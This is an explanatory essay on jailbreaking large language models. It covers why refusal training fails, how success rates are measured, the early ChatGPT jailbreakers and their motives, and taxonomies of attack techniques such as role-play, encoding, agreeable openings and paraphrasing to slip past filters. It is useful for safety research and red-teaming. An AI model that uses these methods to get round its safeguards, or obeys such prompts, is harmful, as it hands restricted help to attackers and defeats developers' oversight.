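# Jailbreaking large language models: methods, motivations and the case for crowd-sourced adversarial testing

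## What a jailbreak is and why safety training leaves gaps

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google turn these models into chat assistants and, before release, train them to decline certain requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model produce content or perform a task that its safeguards should block. The attacker usually needs only the chat window that every customer has.

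*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak precisely enough for experiments. The attacker replaces a restricted request P with a modified request P′, and the attack succeeds if the model's response is an on-topic answer to P, even if that answer is wrong or useless.

The word comes from computing and consumer electronics. Its likely ancestor is the "jail" of Unix-like operating systems, a walled-off part of the file system that confines a program. iPhone owners later made the term popular for removing the limits that Apple had built into the phone, often to install software from outside Apple's store. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and less than a week later the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, noted that people were already calling the tricking of it "jailbreaking". The borrowed word fits only loosely. A jailbroken phone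 runs altered software, whereas a jailbroken chat model is the same model as before, and other users notice nothing. (Anyone who can download a model's parameters can also edit the refusals out of them, which is closer to what phone owners did, but that changes the model and needs no special input.)

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

In the same post Willison distinguished jailbreaking from prompt injection, a term he had popularised that September. He called the two "subtly different" because prompt injection targets software that works by "gluing trusted and untrusted prompts together". Suppose a company builds a recruiting tool on a language model. The tool adds each applicant's résumé to the company's trusted instruction to rate the applicant. The model receives both as one piece of text and has no reliable way to tell instructions from data, so an applicant may raise their own score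 by hiding an instruction in the résumé in white letters on a white page. The victim is the recruiter, who is using the tool normally, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and tries to get around the developer's ban on some kind of content.

Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material that a model reads, which turn it against its user or operator. Willison (2024) returned to the term because he kept seeing people use it to mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, prompt injection covers only cases where an application joins trusted and untrusted text, while jailbreaking means attacks on the safety filters built into models. However, the security vendor Pillar Security points out that OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, two standard catalogues of security risks, file jailbreaking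 under prompt injection because both attacks work through crafted input. The distinction is still worth keeping because the defences differ. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to protect the recruiting tool, since a high score for an applicant is not dangerous content.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers train a chat model in stages and teach it to refuse requests late in the process. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. It picks up languages, programming, chemistry, old ciphers and the style of internet forums, including much that the developer would not want it to share. At this stage, the model continues whatever text it is given and has no settled habit of refusing.

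The developer then trains the model to follow instructions, commonly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, the developer uses data on which responses people prefer to train a second model, the reward model, and then adjusts the language model to earn a higher reward (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*). Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, works similarly. For some categories of request, a polite refusal earns a higher reward than a helpful answer. Some developers have added other methods. An instruction hierarchy ranks the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above text from third parties. Deliberative alignment has the model reason explicitly about whether a request is safe before it answers.

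Shida and colleagues argue that refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place. On their account, reinforcement learning shifts probability among behaviours the model already has, so refusal training makes harmful answers rare without removing the ability to produce them. They argue by analogy with research on how models learn to reason, but their account would explain why rewording a request can bring the harmful answers back.

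Because refusal training is unreliable, developers also put safeguards around the model. One such safeguard is a safety classifier, a separate model that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities released in June 2026. They are smaller AI systems that run during the conversation. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through, and calls this a safety margin. The margin causes false positives (harmless requests that get blocked), and Anthropic accepted more of them for Fable 5 than at any earlier launch. The company can narrow a classifier later. In August 2026 it described rewriting the rules of its biology classifier, which had started out very broad,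 to add detailed exemptions for benign uses.

As a further layer, staff monitor usage for patterns of misuse after the fact. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this reason, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. In the same statement, the company concedes that probably no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

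### Two causes of failure

The usual explanation of why refusal training fails comes from *Jailbroken*. By early 2023, users had posted many jailbreaks online, but nobody had systematically explained why they worked. Wei and colleagues at UC Berkeley proposed two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and tested them by building new attacks based on each.

Competing objectives arise because one model has to continue text plausibly, follow instructions, and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a request in which refusing would violate the other two aims. In one family of attack, the user asks the model to open its reply with a particular agreeable phrase. That instruction is harmless on its own, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. In the pretraining text, a refusal is very unlikely to follow such an opening,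 so the model goes on to give the forbidden answer.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the agreeable opening made the attack work by replacing it with a neutral greeting. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before an adversary does). GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests under the original attack and 6% with the neutral greeting. Those percentages represent only seven and two requests, so the comparison is weak evidence. A similar test gave a clearer result. Instructions that ruled out the usual wording of a refusal succeeded on 25% of requests, while the opposite instructions succeeded on none.

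Mismatched generalization happens when a model gains abilities in pretraining that refusal training doesn't cover, because pretraining draws on far more varied text. Wei and colleagues' clearest case is Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 to follow instructions written in it, but probably nobody had trained it to refuse harmful requests in that form. This ability made it more vulnerable than the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the requests were encoded, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the set, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the text.

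Wei and colleagues predicted from these two causes that larger models alone would not solve the problem. Competing objectives are built into the training target. In InstructGPT, the OpenAI method on which GPT-4 builds, the target rewards responses people prefer but also includes terms that keep the model close to its earlier version and to ordinary text, so even flawless training balances safety against other goals. Mismatched generalization also remains a problem because refusal training has to cover each new ability a model gains. Patching one kind of attack did not help much either. Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, refused every role-play attack in the study, apparently because Anthropic had trained against them, but at least one of the 28 attacks in the pool succeeded for each of the 32 requests.

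Wei and colleagues could not examine the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they called their evidence for the two causes indirect. Much of the later work has tried to find direct evidence in models whose parameters are public.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offers an explanation for why the agreeable opening works. It finds that safety training mostly changes a model's behaviour over the first few tokens of a response, enough to start a refusal. If anything gets the model past those tokens, the rest of the response looks much like the output of a model without safety training. The weakness seems to have lasted, since *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still treats it as normal in current models and proposes having the model assess the request before it commits to an answer.

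Other researchers have looked for competing objectives among a model's attention heads, small components that each move particular information between positions in a text. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) identifies some heads that promote continuing the text and others that promote refusal. Strengthening the refusal heads while weakening the continuation heads steers the model towards safety without retraining. This fits Wei and colleagues' account well, although competition between components is not quite the same as a conflict between training aims.

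Later evidence also supports mismatched generalization. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after a model was trained to refuse some types of a particular attack, most of the types left out of training became more effective. It concludes that the model had learned surface patterns instead of the underlying idea. In a small test on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, Shida and colleagues likewise found that combining individually weak techniques unlocked more harm categories.

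A model often detects that a request is harmful even when a jailbreak succeeds. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports that internal signals associated with harm stay substantially active in a model's middle layers during successful attacks. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) cites work showing that detecting harm and producing a refusal occupy separable directions inside the model. So at least some attacks work because the model detects the harm but doesn't refuse, and defenders could catch these with a monitor that reads the internal signal.

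Researchers still use the original pair of causes. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by them, while *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them a "prominent hypothesis" and refines them according to the kinds of language used at each stage of a model's training. A more recent framing treats a jailbreak as a failure of consistency, since a model should respond the same way to requests with the same intent, however they are presented. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies this idea by training a model to give a disguised request the same refusal it gives the plain one. Its jailbreak test used new harmful requests in the same format as the training data, so it doesn't show how well the method works against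 kinds of disguise that were not in that data.

The prediction about scale looks right so far. Xander Davies, whose team has tested safeguards with most of the leading developers, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* only a weak correlation between a model's general capability and its resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation). He credits improved resistance to investment in defences. The evidence on a related claim in *Jailbroken* is less clear. Wei and colleagues expected that full protection would need safeguards about as sophisticated as the model, because a weaker filter cannot flag content it cannot read. Anthropic's smaller classifiers have done better than this might suggest, but nobody has achieved full protection, so the claim still stands as written.

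### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests, such as most questions about carrying out cyberattacks. Davies stresses that a harmful project takes many exchanges with the model, and that a universal jailbreak keeps yielding accurate answers throughout, whereas a one-off trick may produce a single offensive sentence. Anthropic also describes a minor jailbreak that gets past the classifier but reaches only the safety margin, meaning requests the company blocked out of caution and believes to be mostly harmless.

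This is why a developer can truthfully report both that its model has resisted every universal jailbreak and that people keep jailbreaking it. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that by January 2026 testers had made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences and found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one. Results differ between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organisation FAR.AI uses universal jailbreaks as a common measure and reports finding none against the two strongest models it tested. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* cites research that found tens to hundreds of them in two of four frontier models by combining simple public techniques.

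### Success per attempt and success per target

The standard measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts or of targets (usually individual forbidden requests) on which it works. These two shares can differ greatly.

Suppose a tester has 100 forbidden requests and tries each one 90 times, and every try has a 1% chance of working. The 9,000 attempts yield about 90 successes, a rate of 1% per attempt. The chance that a given request gets through at least once in K tries, each with probability p, is

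$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With p = 0.01 and K = 90, this comes to about 60%, so roughly 60 of the 100 requests end up with a forbidden answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use the same figures in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* to show that a rate can rise without the attack improving. If instead one request works every time and the other 99 never do, the rates per attempt and per target are both 1%, however long the tester keeps going. One can therefore infer little about the rate per target from the rate per attempt without knowing how the successes are spread across the requests.

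Published comparisons have gone wrong on exactly this point. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from picking the most promising of 392 responses to each request, the 31% from a single response. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try becomes 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with no jailbreak at all. When they sampled 50 responses to each, at a setting that makes output more random, 83% of the requests got through at least once. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each. (The two studies used different judges, and many of the requests were hardly harmful to begin with; one asked for tips on using adult dating apps.)

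An attacker who can keep retrying cares about the success rate per target. If monitoring closes accounts after a few blocked attempts, the success rate per attempt is closer to the real risk.

Either rate also depends on who or what judges whether an attempt worked. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and scored the results in several ways. The success rate per request was 96.0% when they checked only for the absence of refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response was specific and convincing. They read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 were translations of the request back into English.

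## The first ChatGPT jailbreakers and their reasons, 2022–2023

Three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), on what it had learned from paying 324 people to attack its chat models. The company recruited 307 of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, and the Upwork freelancers $20 an hour.

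Anthropic asked crowd workers to talk to an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly", on topics of their own choosing. At each turn the assistant offered two responses and the worker picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Anthropic used the picks to train a second model that scores how harmless a response is, then used those scores to make its assistants safer.

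The workers made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types. As measured by the scoring model, larger assistants trained with RLHF were harder to attack, while the other types showed no such trend. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. They rated about 35% of attacks as successful, but people did not agree well on what counted as success. When three other workers reviewed a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement among all the raters was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. It rose to 0.49 when Ganguli and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no.

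The crowd was also narrower than its size would suggest, because about 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Some of them wrote a template asking for an insulting term for a given group and then reused it for one group after another, which made sense because they were paid per task. The dataset contains no attempts to elicit malicious code, although the models had been trained on plenty of code. Some workers asked for bomb or drug recipes, but Ganguli and colleagues could not be sure that those workers knew enough chemistry to judge the replies.

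In informal testing, Anthropic's staff found successful types of attack that do not appear in the crowdworkers' data. One was the role-play attack, in which the user asks the model to play a malevolent character. Paying the crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000, and Ganguli and colleagues put the full cost of the dataset at at least ten times that.

### Release day

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free of charge. Its launch post admitted that the model "will sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that the content filter would probably miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content (OpenAI, 2022). The company asked users to report problems, and its *ChatGPT Feedback Contest* (2022) offered up to twenty people $500 each in credits for its paid services. A third of each entry's score depended on whether it helped OpenAI understand harms that could arise in "non-adversarial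 conditions", and the same criterion broke ties. OpenAI mainly wanted reports of problems that ordinary users might run into, so jailbreaks were a poor fit.

Users jailbroke ChatGPT within hours of its release. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples, mostly from Twitter, in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* (2022). People got forbidden answers by presenting their requests as fiction, as a poem, as a part for an actor, or as material for improving the safety filter. One user asked ChatGPT itself for ways around its guardrails and got a list. But ChatGPT refused a user who claimed to need the information for an accurate novel, and Mowshowitz saw signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards. The examples show that ChatGPT would answer, but not that its answers were any good. Users didn't need them to be, and one set of instructions for hotwiring a car ended with a line saying that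 it was all a joke.

Mowshowitz thought the point of jailbreaking, besides having fun, was to learn how futile this kind of safety training is. He argued that if a model has a capability, tuning its outputs will not remove it, and users will find a way to reach it. Later research on refusal training is consistent with the claim that the capability remains. His prediction that users will reach it has held up for narrow jailbreaks but less well for universal ones, which have become much harder to find in some models since developers added safety classifiers.

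Scott Alexander, another widely read blogger, concluded that the world's leading AI companies did not know how to control their AIs. OpenAI had put a great deal of effort into a chatbot that would not say offensive things, and the public had got it to say them almost at once. The lack of control worried Alexander whether or not a chatbot's offensive remarks matter much. He cited an experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had tried to train a story-writing model never to include violence. Redwood had needed about 6,000 examples of bad output to halve the failure rate. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 might halve it again and that the rate might never reach zero. He expected this kind of training to be good enough for the next few products, but to fail once a single mistake could be disastrous or once a model was clever enough to behave well only while someone was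 watching.

The launch post makes it hard to argue that the failures in general surprised OpenAI, but the company had not published a list of the attacks it expected, so outsiders could not tell which ones it had missed. The admission helps Alexander's case in one way, since OpenAI released the model knowing that it could not make it refuse reliably. OpenAI's defenders can reply that little was at stake, because anyone could find the same information with a search engine. On this view, unreliable safeguards did little damage, and a public release showed where they failed. That defence gets weaker as models become able to give help that a search engine cannot, and Alexander was mostly worried about later models. He and OpenAI's defenders could therefore both be right about ChatGPT and still disagree about what should come next.

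OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times over the winter. According to an *MIT Technology Review* report that Willison quoted in March 2023, OpenAI's researchers had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. This suggests that the public was never the company's only source of attacks.

### Alex Albert and Jailbreak Chat

By early 2023, jailbreaks were scattered over Reddit, Twitter and private chat groups. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, built a website called Jailbreak Chat to bring them together. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, describes how it worked. Albert posted prompts that he had found on forums along with his own, and visitors could add theirs, try other people's, and vote each one up or down according to how well it worked.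 The wider community included anonymous Reddit users, people who worked in technology and university professors. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, used a jailbreak to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. (It chose Gonzaga, which lost.)

OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. Less than two days later Vaibhav Kumar, a master's student at Georgia Tech, found that he could get it to produce forbidden text by hiding the request inside a programming task. Albert generalised the idea so that it worked in ChatGPT and announced the result in a tweet that drew 1.4 million views. Most replies were enthusiastic, but some people asked why he had done it. Albert gave three reasons in *Report #5*, an issue of his newsletter (Albert, 2023).

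The first was that more people find more kinds of attack. Albert wanted others to build on his work, and claimed that "1000 people writing jailbreaks will discover many more novel methods of attack" than ten researchers in a laboratory. It was better to find the faults now, he thought, than five years later in a much more powerful model. (He did not tell OpenAI before posting, on the grounds that it already knew about many of these faults and that they exposed nobody's private data.)

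His second reason was that jailbreaks reveal what is hidden by fine-tuning, the training that follows pretraining and includes RLHF. Albert wanted to know what decisions OpenAI was making at that stage and what guidelines it gave the people who rated responses. He also suspected that fine-tuning made the model's writing duller and less varied. He told Metz, for example, that ChatGPT imitated Ernest Hemingway more closely when jailbroken.

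The argument is partly right, because comparing a model's normal answer with its jailbroken one shows where the developer has set limits. But a jailbroken model is still the fine-tuned model, and someone who asks it to play a villain will get the villain's opinions, which may have little to do with what the model would have written before fine-tuning. OpenAI would have to publish its guidelines for outsiders to learn what it told its raters. Albert was asking for that too, and argued in Vice's *The Amateurs Jailbreaking GPT Say They’re Preventing a Closed-Source AI Dystopia* that if OpenAI decides what a model may say, it should be specific about its values and let the public comment on them.

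The third reason was publicity. Albert thought that a conversation among a small circle on Twitter would eventually concern everyone, and that a jailbreak would catch casual readers' attention in a way that a technical post would not. The press coverage shows that jailbreaks did attract attention. Albert was also building an audience, and the attention helped him, though this doesn't make his reasons insincere. His newsletter gained 1,304 subscribers in the week of the GPT-4 jailbreak, and readers who referred enough friends could earn a hat named after the technique.

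A few hours before Albert's GPT-4 post, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, shared another of Albert's posts about jailbreaking and publicly endorsed the practice. "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models," he wrote in a message that Albert reprinted. Brockman expected the stakes to rise a lot over time and said models would need to withstand great adversarial pressure. He added that OpenAI was considering a bounty programme or a network of red-teamers.

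In practice, OpenAI was less welcoming. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but would warn, suspend or ban users who kept breaking its rules. It accepted bug reports but did not pay for them. Kumar told Vice that OpenAI should start a bug bounty (a standing offer of payment for privately reported faults) or recruit a larger and more varied red team. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher on the red team for GPT-4, said publicly that red teaming of this kind was "far from sufficient".

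There is some evidence that the attention led to repairs. When Vice's reporters tried Kumar's prompts a week after receiving them, GPT-4 no longer gave the same answers. A request that had produced instructions for overdosing on pills now produced advice on overcoming addiction. The repair looked hasty in places. One response opened with an attack on atheists and ended with a call for tolerance. Albert and Kumar both said that GPT-4 was harder to jailbreak than its predecessor.

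But whether a fault was fixed depended heavily on who reported it. In Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023), Rumman Chowdhury, who helped organise a public red-teaming contest that summer, called the usual process "scattershot". She said that someone finds a fault, it goes viral, and the company may then fix it if the fault is bad enough or the person who reported it is influential.

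### What 28 jailbreakers said about their motives

Few jailbreakers explained themselves in public at such length as Albert. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had attacked language models, and they reported the results in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023). They started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer and somebody who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

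The interviews took place by video call and came to almost 27 hours of recordings. Inie and colleagues did not explain the aims of the study at the start, so as not to steer the answers, and they asked people to share their screens and attack a model live. They then labelled passages in the transcripts, ending up with 265 labels and more than 2,000 marked passages, and grouped these into broader themes. The method is called grounded theory. It builds an account of an activity from what participants say and is not meant to estimate how common anything is. (The same interviews produced a catalogue of attack strategies, which belongs with the techniques themselves.)

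Most of the interviewees attacked models for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Willison had already turned the activity into a party game in which players try to make ChatGPT suggest crimes, and some interviewees described playing similar games with a fixed target. Others had no target and were curious about what the model would do. One described getting trapped in trial and error for an hour or two without meaning to start. Some treated the models as a new medium for making art.

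Many were also concerned about harm, mainly from misinformation, automated hacking, and software that takes text from strangers. Several interviewees thought rude language was unimportant when the only person to see it was the one who had asked for it. One interviewee had explained prompt injection to somebody who then tried it on a website that generated illustrated stories for children, and the site began to show pictures of beheadings. Another wanted to stop people believing that OpenAI had its models under control, which is close to Alexander's point.

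There were more ordinary motives too. Some interviewees worked on professional red teams or did research in the field, and one admitted hoping to be hired for such work. Many mentioned the social reward of contributing to the discussion, or just of getting a lot of attention online. One person can have several of these motives, and someone who starts out of curiosity may well continue because a post was popular.

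The sample limits what one can conclude from this. Inie and colleagues recruited people who posted openly, and such people are likely to enjoy showing others what they have found. Anyone who kept their jailbreaks private had little chance of being asked. Women were also scarce. The researchers approached twelve practitioners who were not men, and only four agreed to talk. They suggest that women may be less interested in tinkering with technology, and leave the question to future research, but the imbalance also reflects who was willing to be interviewed. One interviewee later joined the project as an author and helped to analyse the transcripts. The acknowledgements list Willison and Mowshowitz among the participants, so the study is not fully independent of the other accounts from this period.

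The study's most important gap is that it leaves out malicious jailbreaking. Inie and colleagues define the activity they studied as non-malicious and count only the open sharing of attacks, so a criminal who jailbreaks a model to write scam messages falls outside the study. They report that none of their interviewees wanted to do harm, but note that people would be unlikely to confess this to a researcher. We can therefore learn a good deal from the study about why people published jailbreaks in the winter of 2022–23, but almost nothing about what share of all jailbreaking was harmless.

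A malicious user would probably behave differently from a hobbyist. Someone who wants to commit fraud needs an answer that works, while a hobbyist can be satisfied with a funny one. A fraudster also has a reason to keep a good jailbreak private, because developers read the same forums and publishing it shortens its life. But malicious users didn't have to write their own jailbreaks. Anybody could copy a prompt from Jailbreak Chat, so we can infer little from its writer's good intentions about how other people used it. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that she mostly saw playful hacking, but she thought people could use the same methods in less playful ways.

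### Would 1,000 amateurs beat ten experts?

Albert's first reason is the main argument for crowd-sourced testing, and simple arithmetic shows roughly when it works. If one attempt in 10,000 exposes a fault in a model, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of another, then the earlier formula for repeated attempts on a single request gives the chance that a crowd finds the fault at least once. Here p is 1 in 10,000 and K is the number of attempts the whole crowd makes. If ten people try once each, the chance that at least one of them finds the fault is 0.1%. With a thousand people it is about 10%, so they will usually miss it as well. With 100,000 attempts it is above 99.99%. Finding rare faults therefore takes a very large crowd, which a model with millions of users will have even if its developer doesn't ask for one.

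However, the formula depends on the number of attempts, not the number of people, and experts try more than once. If ten experts make 100 attempts each, they match the thousand amateurs. If they are also ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, their chance rises to 63%, and the amateurs would need to make ten attempts each to catch up. So Albert's numbers alone don't show whether a crowd would beat the experts. The crowd would have to make enough additional attempts to outweigh the experts' advantage in skill.

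Cases from the period give mixed support for crowd-sourced testing. GPT-4 is the strongest case in its favor. OpenAI had hired people to attack the model for months before release, yet Kumar found a working attack in less than two days (though OpenAI may have known of something similar). The Anthropic study is less encouraging. Its workers made 7,871 attacks on the RLHF models without a single successful role-play attack, although staff found that role-play worked on those models. If each attempt had independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a successful role-play attack, the chance of seeing none would have been about 0.04%. Either the workers thought of role-play much less often than that, or their attempts were far from independent. Both are plausible, since a few dozen people wrote most of the attacks and tended to repeat themselves. The public then found role-play attacks on ChatGPT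 within a day, which shows that a larger and keener crowd could find them, but Anthropic's staff had discovered the technique months earlier.

Copying prompts breaks the formula's assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose 100,000 people attack a model using only 100 different prompts, each used 1,000 times. If a copy always gives the same result as the original, the crowd has effectively made only 100 attempts, and its chance of finding the one-in-10,000 fault falls from near certainty to about 1%. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because a model's output is partly random and a copied prompt sometimes succeeds where the original failed. But more copies will not help if finding the fault requires an idea that none of the 100 prompts contains.

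Early jailbreakers often copied each other. Jailbreak Chat existed so that people could reuse each other's prompts, and visitors could use its votes to find the ones that already worked. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues put the active community at "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter", who would adopt each other's ideas and "mess around with the same idea over and over". This is one person's impression, and it leaves out many people on Reddit and elsewhere. But if it is even roughly right, the number of people inventing new methods was closer to Albert's ten researchers than to his thousand amateurs.

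Copying is also useful, though. Albert made Kumar's idea for the GPT-4 jailbreak work more widely, which he could not have done if Kumar had kept it secret. Professional red-teamers also took ideas from Twitter when they began to assemble their own tools. People who build on a known attack are more likely to succeed than people who start from nothing, and they quickly show a developer how many variations a fix has to cover. But they are less likely to look elsewhere, so a flaw unlike any already known might go unnoticed for a long time, even with a hundred thousand people trying.

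## The techniques found in shared prompts

The prompts that early jailbreakers posted are probably the best record of how much they copied each other. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts of all kinds from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly based on users' labels. The paper is named after the most famous jailbreak, which asks ChatGPT to play a character with no rules.

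Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks by wording alone. They counted how many single-character changes were needed to turn one prompt into another, linked prompts that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to find clusters. More than nine in ten of the 131 clusters had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters came from two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones came from 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

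People reworked a few successful prompts for months, but they also produced more than a hundred other clusters, most of which soon disappeared. The 131 clusters may represent far fewer separate ideas, because the same trick written in different words ends up in different clusters. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, and 28 continued for more than 100 days. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection, and one cluster took 142 days to reach Reddit.

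### How well the prompts of 2023 worked

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) had already studied a smaller collection of 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat. Three of the researchers sorted the prompts independently, then compared results and revised the categories until they agreed on ten patterns in three types. Pretending changes the setting of a request, for example by turning it into a game or an experiment. Attention shifting gives the model a different task, such as translation, whose result contains the forbidden answer. Privilege escalation tries to make the model respond as if its restrictions were switched off. A prompt could belong to more than one type, and 76 of the 78 involved pretending.

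Liu and colleagues then tried every prompt on 40 questions that broke OpenAI's usage rules, five times each, on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The 31,200 queries cost about $400, and they had to judge every answer by hand. Their text gives GPT-4's success rate as 87.2%, but according to their own counts, that is GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate and GPT-4's is about 75%. Even these rates overstate the effect of the jailbreaks, because GPT-4 always answered ten of the 40 questions, on political campaigning and government decisions, with or without a jailbreak. Without those ten, the rates fall to about 83% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66% for GPT-4.

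The success rates for individual patterns are even less reliable. The pattern that simulates the jailbreaking process had the highest rate, 93.5%, but only two of the 78 prompts used it.

Shen and colleagues ran a larger test with a similar problem. They combined five prompts from each of the 11 biggest clusters with 390 questions and tested them on six models. On GPT-3.5 the average success rate was 69%, but the same questions got an answer 41% of the time with no jailbreak, partly because many of them asked for things like legal or financial advice. Some jailbreaks even caused refusals. One prompt had ChatGPT play a character with a single purpose in life, and in that role it refused to write campaign emails that it would otherwise have written. Five of the best prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

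After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. However, when Shen and colleagues changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%. This suggests that the new safeguard mostly recognised particular wordings. Earlier that year, Liu and colleagues had found that one version of the Do Anything Now prompt succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts, while a version from March succeeded in all 200. They attributed the difference to OpenAI having started to block the less successful version.

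These success rates are out of date because they all describe models from 2023. The paraphrasing result remains more relevant because it shows why people can still use the idea behind a prompt after the prompt is removed from circulation.

### What a collection of prompts leaves out

A collection of prompts contains only finished text, so it can't show how people arrived at that text or what else they did. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people about their methods and, from more than 300 passages in those interviews, catalogued 12 strategies and 35 techniques in five categories. Language strategies change the form of the text, for instance by using code or a different tone. Rhetorical strategies borrow from the ways people persuade each other. "Possible worlds" strategies describe a setting with different ethics or physics, while fictionalizing strategies rely on existing genres and characters.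 Stratagems use knowledge of how the model and the chat window work, such as pressing the button for a new response in the hope of a better one.

Someone who does this 20 times has still used only one prompt, so the tactic would never show up in a collection like Jailbreak Chat. It also makes the prompt seem more effective than it is if the prompt's author reports only that it worked.

The catalogue has no success rates, and Inie and colleagues don't claim it is complete. One interviewee objected to calling these methods a toolbox, because people know what a tool does, and compared them to a "pile of powders and potions". The researchers noted that individual techniques often go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them, which fits what happened to the prompts of 2023.

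Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, instead observed people attacking a model under fixed conditions. They gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine kinds of task ranged from eliciting gender bias to extracting a hidden word. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (14%) succeeded. The researchers labelled each conversation by hand with one or more of seven families, defined by how an attack gets past the safeguards, plus two extra categories.

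| Family | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (planted examples, false premises, gradual escalation) | 198 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload (distracting or overwhelming the model) | 289 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
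| Extra category: ready-made text found by machine | 51 | 23.5% |
| Extra category: no technique | 110 | 6.4% |

I wouldn't read much into the order of the families, because most of the gaps are small enough to be chance and the tasks differed in difficulty. On one task, breaking an arbitrary rule, some attacks succeeded nearly half the time. Encoding may also have come last because small models often can't read encoded text, as Wei and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The ranking could be quite different for a large model.

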